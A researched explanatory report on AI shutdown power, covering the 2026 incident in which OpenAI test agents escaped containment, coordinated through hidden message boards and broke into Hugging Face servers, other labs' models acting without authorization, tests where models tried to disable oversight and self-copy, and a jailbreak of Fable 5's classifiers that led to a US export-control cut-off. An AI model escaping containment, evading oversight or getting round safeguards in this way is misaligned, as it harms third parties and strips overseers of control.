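# Off switches for advanced AI: who should have the power to shut systems down

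## What an AI off switch is

An AI off switch is any arrangement that lets people stop or restrict an AI system. A company's ability to cut off a customer counts as one, and so does a government's right to order a model offline. Politicians and journalists usually call it a "kill switch", as in the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US Congress proposed in July 2026.

Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, told the journalist Hall that a factory has one big switch for all its machines, but that for AI the idea is "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality" (*What even is an AI kill switch?*). The main reason, according to *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026), is that a powerful AI system runs across many computers, so pulling one plug can't shut it down.

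### The systems in question

Most proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. In the summer of 2026 these included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A trained model consists of its model weights, a very large set of numbers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Running a trained model to produce outputs is called inference, and it happens in a data center each time a chatbot answers a user. Training is a separate process, so a developer can pause work on its next model while the current one keeps answering users. Taking a model offline stops inference but leaves the weights intact, so the developer can restore the service later.

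How much a developer can stop depends on where the model's weights are. A hosted model's weights stay on the provider's servers, and users reach the model over the internet. If the developer publishes the weights, as with an open-weight model, other people can run their own copies. Hugging Face, which runs a platform for storing and sharing models, encountered this difference in July 2026 while investigating a break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) recounts that staff first submitted the attacker's logs to hosted frontier models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own machines, where no provider could block their requests.

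That independence also puts open-weight models beyond their developers' control. Nobody can recall published weights the way a provider can withdraw a hosted model from all its users at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace, according to a summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD).

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to produce what its safeguards should block. Claude Fable 5 had filters that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. In *The Law of Stop*, the law professor Perez (2026) recounts that somebody demonstrated a way around these filters, and that the US government gave this as its reason for the June 2026 order that led Anthropic to take Fable 5 and a related model offline.

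Loss of control is a situation in which human oversight fails to constrain an AI system. Unlike a jailbreak, it doesn't require a person who wants something from the model. The worry is mostly about agents, which are AI systems that act through tools such as web browsers, program code and online accounts. If an agent under test leaves its test environment and enters another company's computers without being told to, its developer has lost control of it, at least for a time.

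### Four parts

Stopping such a system requires four things, and the system keeps running if any of them is missing. Someone has to detect a problem, and someone has to decide to act on it. Whoever gives the order needs the legal right to give it (shutdown authority), and whoever receives the order needs the technical means to carry it out (shutdown capability).

People may not use an off switch even when they have the means and the right to do so. Perez describes an accident at a transit station in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026, when a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his clothing caught in the steps. The danger was visible and anyone present had the right to press the marked stop button, but riders walked past for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later.

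With AI, the other parts are harder too. The signs of trouble are often in logs that only the developer's staff can read, and Nitzberg worries that people will have to choose before they have all the facts. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) distinguish technical control from institutional control. Technical control means that people can in fact monitor and stop a system. Institutional control also requires identifiable people with the information, authority, independence and time to decide on a stop, and the researchers want those people to answer for it if they fail to act. Their model is the cord on a Toyota assembly line, which any worker may pull to halt the factory without being punished.

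Perez tried to find out which part is usually missing. Two language models from different laboratories coded about 1,400 entries in the AI Incident Database, a collection of harms involving AI, under a protocol that Perez had fixed in advance. In roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents that Perez retained, nobody stopped the system. The missing part varied with the kind of harm. With deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scoring, a practical way to intervene usually existed, but nobody had clear authority to use it. With vehicles, robots and agents, a practical way to intervene was mostly missing.

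A collection of harms will include few systems that someone stopped in time, so the 80 percent figure probably exaggerates how rarely people stop systems. This bias affects the contrast between legal and technical gaps less, but that contrast depends on two language models' assessments of what people could have done.

### From throttling to full shutdown

The mildest action is to throttle a system, which means limiting how fast it works or how much it does. An operator can also refuse a single request, end a session or suspend an account. Scribner describes MuleSoft's "Agent Kill Switch", a commercial product that lets a business halt one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, an entire company account. It blocks the passwords and digital keys that the agent needs.

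Perez explains that this can be enough because a model asked to send an email produces only a request to send it. An ordinary program with access to the email account does the sending. If the operator revokes the program's access, the email does not go out, whatever the model produces.

Full shutdown means withdrawing a model from all its users or cutting the power to the machines that run it. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes that the same choice between narrow and broad action exists at every level. For example, an operator can disconnect one chip or a whole data center. Broader action does more collateral damage. Taking a hosted model offline to stop one attacker also cuts off every hospital and business that uses it. Feldgoise and colleagues therefore want whoever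 issues an order to work out where the incident originates, what action would end it with the least disruption, who controls the means to take that action, and how to check that it worked.

The guide compares all this with the emergency shutdown systems of refineries and chemical plants. In a typical plant, sensors measure something like pressure, and a controller closes valves or cuts power if the reading passes a limit that engineers chose beforehand. The controller doesn't wait for a manager's approval. Stock exchanges work on the same principle, as Rosenbacke and colleagues note. They halt trading when prices move past a preset level, so that nobody has to decide in a panic.

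For AI, the comparison describes the goal well but what exists poorly. No agreed measurement, like the pressure in a tank, separates a safe model from a dangerous one. Stopping can also be dangerous. Perez notes that abruptly halting a chemical process can cause the very release the halt was meant to prevent, which is why operators shut such processes down in a set order. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have a stop button or similar procedure that brings them to a halt "in a safe state", but it leaves open what a safe state is for an agent halfway through a thousand bank transfers. Unlike a chemical reaction, a sufficiently capable agent might also act to prevent its own shutdown.

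### Who can stop a system today

Today the people who can shut a model down are mainly its developer and whoever operates the hardware. If one company controls the servers, the physical act is easy. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, told Hall that at a local level "you literally unplug a cable". *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) likewise calls shutdown "relatively technically straightforward" so long as the AI systems are confined to data centers. However, the developer may not own those data centers. Feldgoise and colleagues use the term "intervention owner" for whoever has technical control at a given point. The intervention owner may be a cloud company or a network operator that had no part in building the model. For an open-weight model, everyone who runs a copy is an intervention owner.

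Others can do much less. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, independent evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop anything. Governments have few laws designed for shutting down AI systems. Perez found no AI-specific legal instrument in the United States that gives anyone the power to halt a running system, and the June 2026 order was an export control, which restricts passing technology to foreign countries or foreign persons. The EU AI Act requires organizations that use a high-risk system to suspend it in some circumstances, but does not specify who may order a suspension or on what evidence. The AI Kill Switch Act would give that authority to the US Department of Homeland Security, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

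For the most part, companies decide whether to stop their own systems. Vermeer doubts that they have much reason to, since they would lose money and fall behind competitors. Developers have sometimes paused anyway. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted some tests of its models' hacking ability that summer and suspended its higher-risk training on unreleased models for several weeks. But these were pauses in testing and training, after something had gone wrong. Withdrawing a product that customers pay for would be a harder test of Vermeer's point.

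### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company had removed the intruder and reported the break-in to law enforcement, but it was still investigating and did not know whose model was responsible. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own.

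They came from an internal test of hacking ability, which OpenAI was running with reduced safeguards. Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Without human direction, the agents got out of the closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's solutions. OpenAI called it "an unprecedented cyber incident" and later deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and barred its researchers from using it.

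Later investigations showed that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to keep apart were exchanging messages, by Perez's account, and that some 700 of them joined the attack. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

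OpenAI had seen signs of trouble well before that. In late May, an internal team noticed that an agent was using an unauthorized message board and that agents had reached the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the agents. The people on call decided that the test did not need to stop, Axios reports. In early July, the agents' activity brought down an internal service. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, which also wiped the message board, and the tests resumed. The leaders handling that response did not know the board existed or what it meant. By July 8 the agents had a new board, and on July 11 they were running code at Hugging Face. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on July 19, three days after Hugging Face's public notice, and on July 20 it connected the tests to the activity at Hugging Face.

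OpenAI could have halted its own test without anyone's permission. It had evidence, but this was scattered among people who did not put it together, and when an alert reached staff who could have acted, they chose to carry on. Hugging Face recognized the danger and acted on it, but could only defend its own servers. It could not have halted the agents at their source because it did not know where that was.

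*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) sets out remedies that deal largely with detecting problems and deciding what to do about them. OpenAI promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI eventually aims for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would come close to the chemical plant's automatic trip. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, the company made that estimate already knowing how the incident unfolded, and people can receive a warning and still let a test continue, as they did after the alert of June 27.

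Other disclosures followed that summer. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three intrusions by Claude models, and Anthropic later added a fourth. Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions in a test at the UK AI Security Institute. A Meta model hacked another company, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Google had known about three similar cases since July and made them public in September after a newspaper asked (Willison, 2026). Reuters traces the Meta and Anthropic cases to configuration errors that gave the models internet access, whereas OpenAI's agents escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw.

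### Three questions

*White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (Reuters, 2026) reports that two days after OpenAI's disclosure, the White House was following the incident and the AI Kill Switch Act had been made public. Klaassen and Frazier object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that lawmakers who want such a switch have left it dangerously unclear who would use it, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The wider dispute centers on three questions.

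Vermeer thinks local measures could have been enough for the incidents so far, but calls stopping AI on a global scale "an almost impossible thing to do".

Developers now hold most of the capability to shut AI systems down. Other candidates for the authority to order a shutdown include a government department, several bodies that would have to agree, and an international institution.

An official with the power to take a dangerous model offline within hours can also use it on a harmless one for political or commercial reasons. Foreign governments that depend on American models have begun to worry about this. Politico reported that in July 2026, after the White House abruptly restricted new models, Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked US diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" in American technology.

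## The shutdown of two Anthropic models in June 2026

The restrictions behind that talk applied to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026. Both run on the same underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its program for defensive security work. Fable 5 was the public version. Anthropic set its filters (classifiers) to err heavily towards blocking, so they also stopped many requests that were probably harmless. The company calls this band of requests a safety margin.

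A week before the launch, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to submit advanced models for up to 30 days of government review before release. Participation was voluntary, and the order expressly created no licensing requirement, according to *License to model* (2026), an overview by the law firm HSF Kramer. Anthropic gave the government a preview. A person close to the company said the government then approved the release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

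### From Amazon's finding to the cut-off

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, was also testing Fable 5 that week. Its researchers found a way past the safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding with White House officials and then with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, this happened almost by accident, while Jassy was on a scheduled call about something else. But a person familiar with Amazon's discussions said the administration had asked for feedback, Cai and Haslett (2026) report in *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*. Jassy also told Bessent that the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those from other labs, were a concern.

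By Friday morning, the White House chief of staff, the national cyber director and other senior officials were discussing what to do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then had three calls with them. According to Cai and Haslett, Amodei argued that the bypass was specific and much less serious than a jailbreak that would remove all the guardrails. The officials had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt they had "proof". They urged Anthropic to pull Fable voluntarily, and a source close to the company says they gave it 90 minutes.

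At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed an individual license to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the requirement covered foreign workers inside the United States, including Anthropic's own. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaches.

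Read literally, the letter allowed Americans to keep using both models, so it did not order a shutdown. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Both models were offline by 10 p.m. Anthropic's other models kept running.

A licensing rule for foreigners worked as an off switch largely because Anthropic did not know who its users were. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. If it does, a similar letter could cut off only foreigners.

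### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the administration, gave the administration's account on X the next day. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way through the guardrails that separate Fable from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, he said the administration asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and issued the export control "reluctantly" after Amodei declined. Sacks wanted the restriction lifted once Anthropic had patched the flaw.

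In the letter, Lutnick described the danger as one of espionage. Reuters reports that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, but Lutnick gave Anthropic no details of how this might happen. Other officials were harsher in private. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes one who blamed the company's "recklessness" and reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities.

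Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. It says the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. According to Anthropic, the government had offered only verbal evidence, and no tester had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking tasks. Anthropic suspected that no developer could yet rule out narrow jailbreaks, and argued that if one were reason enough to recall a product, hardly any developer could release a new model.

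Anthropic later reviewed Amazon's report with Amazon and the government, and tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The company concluded that the bypass had reached into the safety margin but not beyond it.

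Some outside experts agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's findings and said they involved prompts for defensive work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, had spoken with the technical staff involved and said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. Both publicly opposed the controls, so they were not neutral.

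The public evidence on how serious the bypass was favors Anthropic but is incomplete. The comparison indicates that what Amazon got out of Fable was ordinary, though it doesn't rule out that a more determined attacker could have got more with the same trick. The National Security Agency's reading of the findings might be relevant to that question, but the government did not make it public during the dispute.

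Whether Anthropic refused to cooperate depends partly on what officials asked for. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the first call contained no details, just the request to take Fable down within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. Both sides' accounts are consistent with officials asking for a withdrawal and Anthropic keeping the model up while it argued. A company can decline to withdraw a product and still be willing to patch it, so Sacks and Anthropic may be describing the same calls. But their accounts conflict elsewhere. Officials say they heard that Amodei was unavailable because of a wellness retreat, which Anthropic calls "absolutely false".

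A week after the letter, Trump said that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly" and was not a national security threat, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn't See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026). The praise may refer only to how the company responded to the order, but it is hard to reconcile with the charge of recklessness.

Officials also disagreed about what would end the restrictions. Sacks asked for a patch. An administration official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had hardened its own national security apparatus, a condition that no patch from Anthropic could have met.

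### Who lost access

Fable's users lost a product that had been available for four days, but the loss was greater for security teams that used Mythos to find flaws in their own software. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the controls, and within days nearly 150 had signed. They feared that American developers would respond to the controls by removing abilities that defenders need.

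Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, writes in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that an earlier version of Mythos, Mythos Preview, helped the Firefox team fix 271 bugs in a single release. By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, which had patched 97 of them. Mythos was clearly finding real flaws, but the maintainers were so far behind on repairs that a pause of two or three weeks in finding new ones probably did limited harm.

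Foreign customers had a different worry, since the letter targeted them. Many allied governments were already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a country dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". A week before the letter, the White House had issued a memorandum meant to ensure that no company could disable an AI system that American forces depend on, but allies had no such assurance about the American models they relied on.

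Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued the US government on June 23. It said its Canadian teams' loss of Fable had significantly harmed its business.

### The terms of the return

The government lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick exempted a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access this way, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (quoted in Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Fable remained restricted until June 30, when the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. Public access returned on July 1,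 nineteen days after the cut-off. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over when its foreign Glasswing partners could regain access to Mythos.

Lutnick listed Anthropic's commitments in a letter that Reuters saw. The company would look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

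Anthropic published a longer list. It promised selected government partners early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so they could test both before a broad release. It would tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary standard for the industry. It had also trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases but raised more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging.

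If Anthropic's tests are right, the patch itself added little safety, because it stopped Fable from doing work that many weaker models would do on request. The government gained more from the other terms, which apply to models that did not yet exist. Lutnick wrote afterwards that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as quoted in CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. The executive order of June 2 had disclaimed any such approval, and R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* calls the letter the mandatory preclearance that the order had ruled out.

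### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, went through a milder version of the same process. Before launch, the company showed the government what the model could do. On June 26, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners whose identities it had shared with officials. OpenAI described this as a "short-term step" towards wider availability, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company did not consider the process quite optimal.

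This was a request with no public order behind it. But OpenAI had just seen Anthropic argue with officials over a withdrawal and lose its two best models the same day. HSF Kramer asks how voluntary such reviews can be after that. An informal request is also harder to challenge than Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, because courts and legislators have no legal text to examine.

### The export-control route

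The letter's legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the Commerce Department restricts exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations.

Lutnick cited two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, in the regulations, lets BIS inform a company that particular exports need a license if it sees an unacceptable risk that they will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. It takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a new rule, and the government does not publish it. The second, in the Act itself, allows interim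 controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power before.

Commerce fairly often sends "is informed" letters in the chip trade to require licenses for sales to particular Chinese buyers. The breadth of this letter was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Commerce used a rule about Russian and Chinese military intelligence to restrict every foreigner in the world, including Legion's staff in Canada. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for fearing foreign spies, but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on those grounds.

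The deemed-export rule extended the letter to people inside the United States. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If a company shows a restricted design to a Canadian engineer in its California office, the law treats the design as exported to Canada.

### Is using a model an export?

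A design can cross a border or be read by an engineer, but it is less clear what crosses the border when somebody in Toronto types a question to a model on an American server and gets an answer. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) separates three things Commerce might be trying to control, and the legal case is different for each.

The model weights fit the rules best, since they are the technology itself. But controlling the weights would hardly affect ordinary users, who never receive them when using a hosted model. It would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might be the researchers needed to fix the problem.

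Commerce might also be trying to control what the model produces. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks, so an answer that helped somebody build such a tool could arguably count as technology. But to justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block such answers, and the two sides disagree about whether they can.

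The broadest possibility is to treat any use of the running model as an export, but Rozenshtein doubts that the current rules cover this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* develops the objection. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and BIS explained in 2016 that briefly looking at an item or merely being able to access it does not necessarily count as one. Fable's users send prompts and receive text, but never see the weights, architecture or source code. BIS has also classified cloud computing as a service outside the regulations, and using Fable looks much the same.

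Commerce would probably reply by pointing to distillation, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of copying its models' abilities in this way. If enough answers let a competitor reproduce the technology, giving access to the model might amount to releasing the technology slowly. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer runs a translated version called object code. A skilled engineer can, with difficulty, work backwards from object code to source code, but the deemed-export rule still doesn't cover object code. If sharing object code isn't a release even though the source code can be reconstructed from it, it's hard to see why sharing a chatbot's answers should be a release because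 they can be used for distillation.

BIS's past opinions also weaken Commerce's position. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control so long as no technology or source code was transferred. They were still on its website in June 2026. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access to controlled technology from abroad. Critics of the letter infer that BIS did not already have this authority. That inference is weak by itself, because legislators sometimes pass a bill only to remove a doubt, but the three opinions make it fairly persuasive.

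Other objections are based on free speech. Courts have treated published computer code as protected expression in some cases, and Legion argues that Fable and its outputs are informational materials that the government may not restrict in this way. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

Rozenshtein's article was more generous, finding the authority at least "facially plausible". But it appeared on June 15, a day before Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter, and its most promising argument for Commerce concerned dangerous outputs. The letter imposes the license requirement on the models themselves and does not mention particular outputs, so the objections in the Harvard Law Review essay, which could draw on the letter's text, look stronger.

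Anthropic chose to negotiate, and Commerce lifted the restrictions a week after Legion sued, before any court had settled whether the legal theory behind them was valid. Commerce could therefore use the same theory in another letter.

### No published standard

Rozenshtein's main objection to the letter is that, even if it was lawful, companies had no rule for predicting when such an order would come. He calls it "standardless" and says it rested on disputed facts and personal conflicts, at a time when Anthropic was already fighting a Pentagon blacklisting in court. He argues that if the government is going to switch frontier models on and off, Congress should set meaningful standards and a defined process. Amodei had asked for a similar law, with safeguards against arbitrary use, days before the letter arrived.

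A standard would have to settle what kind of danger justifies an order. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two possible tests. Under the first, the government acts only if a model adds materially to what an adversary can already do with other tools. Anthropic's defense assumes this test. Under the second, a dangerous ability is enough, even if other models share it. This test would cover almost every frontier model, but there is a serious argument for it. Nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, so waiting for proof that it is new may mean acting too late. The second test is also much easier to apply, because officials don't need to know what every other model can do. Hoefer expects agencies to move towards it for that reason, whether or not it is the right test.

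Commerce did not say which test it had used. The administration restricted Anthropic's models but not other public models that could reproduce Amazon's results, which fits neither test well. The decision might fit the first test if officials believed that the bypass exposed abilities unique to Mythos, as Sacks suggested, but they published no evidence for that.

BIS could have announced a threshold that applied to all developers. Mayer Brown suggests a holding category in the control list for items that BIS has not yet classified, so that all developers would know what level of ability concerns the government. A year earlier, however, the administration had announced that it would rescind a Biden-era rule placing model weights under export control.

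On June 18, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in a *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the public notice process that the Act requires for emerging technologies, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, and who in the administration decided whether access could be restored. They requested answers by June 26, the day Lutnick allowed the first Mythos users to regain access.

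## Why politicians across parties want a power to shut AI down

Five weeks after the House members sent Lutnick their questions, the AI Kill Switch Act followed from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas. The bill would require the largest developers to keep a working way to shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, justifies the bill by citing the break-in at Hugging Face and the June cut-off, when the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models.

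### The case for a government power

Supporters want a shutdown power mainly for harms that spread too fast for courts and ordinary regulation. An agency usually has to publish a draft rule and collect comments, which can take months. A court can act within days, but only after someone knows whom to sue. Hamza Chaudhry, who leads work on AI and national security at the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, believes that frontier systems will soon be able to run cyberattacks "at machine speed". OpenAI's agents were running code at Hugging Face eight days before OpenAI began stopping its tests.

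A shutdown order would not have helped much in those eight days, though, because nobody yet knew whose agents they were. The need to act quickly is a reason for a shutdown power only if officials also learn about incidents quickly. Lieu and Moran seem to accept this, since their bill also requires developers to report incidents. Moran had already introduced a separate AI Incident Reporting Act in late June, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

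Another part of the argument is that a developer that leaves a dangerous system running keeps the revenue, or in OpenAI's case the test results, while other people suffer much of the damage. Hugging Face gained nothing from OpenAI's test but had to find and remove the intruder. Courts can make the developer pay for some of the damage, but only afterwards, and no company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. A developer that considers only its own losses will therefore sometimes run a system it should stop, even if it isn't reckless.

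No federal statute requires developers to be able to stop their systems, according to Lieu's office. Several large companies have agreed to show new models to US officials before release, but this commitment is voluntary and does not mandate a kill switch, according to the German broadcaster DW. The lack of a requirement matters less for today's hosted models, two of which Anthropic took offline in under five hours, than for agents, where Perez found that a practical way to intervene was mostly missing. It will also matter more as people give AI bigger jobs. Supporters believe, in the words of the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), that failures that are manageable today "become intolerable" in systems that run critical infrastructure or defense.

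Supporters also expect officials to act in an emergency even if Congress hasn't passed a suitable law, using whatever law is available. By passing one in advance, legislators can decide who gives the order, what evidence that person needs and how a company can object. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, another advocacy group, praised Lieu and Moran for acting "before a crisis forces the question".

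An export control leaves a dangerous model running for Americans if the developer can check its users' nationality. The export control took both of Anthropic's models offline the same evening because the company could not check this.

The lack of a legal requirement is a reason to make developers build an off switch, but a law could do that and still leave developers in charge of the switch. The case for giving officials the authority to shut a system down depends on how quickly harm could happen and on the developer's incentives.

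Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates thinks the discussion is premature. He told NBC News that AI systems can't yet seize computers by themselves and resist shutdown, and he wants policymakers to require monitoring instead (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). This is a reasonable answer to people who fear a machine that nobody can stop, but it doesn't address the argument about incentives, which applies equally to an obedient system whose owner prefers to keep it running. Monitoring also helps only if someone acts on the alerts, which OpenAI's staff did not do in June.

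### Different reasons for wanting control

Lieu's argument is about public safety. In the July press release, he says the world is "moving from AI that answers questions to AI that takes actions", and he wants the government to have "the clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models". In August he compared the bill to crash testing for cars. "We don't slow down how they build their models," he told CNBC, as quoted in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). But if a finished model turns out to have a catastrophic flaw, he argues, either the company or the government must be able to shut it down. He does not want the maker of a dangerous product to be the only one who decides whether it stays on the market. A recall would be a closer comparison than a crash test, because the bill applies to models that customers are already using.

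Moran is more positive about the technology. In the same press release, he says AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should", and that stewardship "means making sure humans keep the capability to control the technology we build". On its own, this is a weaker demand than Lieu's, because a developer could meet it by having a reliable off switch and the judgment to use it. The bill Moran co-sponsored goes further and gives a federal department the final say.

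Some of the bill's outside supporters are more concerned with national security. Connor Leahy, the US executive director of the campaign group ControlAI, wants the government to be able to stop increasingly autonomous AI systems "when they threaten national security". Leahy also sees the bill as a step towards addressing the risk of human extinction from superintelligent AI. Chaudhry worries about cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and mentions controlled tests in which models tried to disable their own oversight and copy themselves onto outside servers. Chaudhry calls having both the technical means and the legal authority to deactivate such systems "a national security necessity". Commerce also relied on national security in June, a rationale that tends to leave the decision to officials who can say little about their evidence.

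Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, distrust AI companies. When they introduced their AI evaluation bill in 2025, Hawley said the risks of Big Tech's AI "continue to grow unchecked and underreported", and Blumenthal said AI companies "have rushed to market with products that are unsafe for the public" (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First*, 2025). A year later, after the summer's incidents, they pressed congressional leaders for a vote on the bill and wrote, "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

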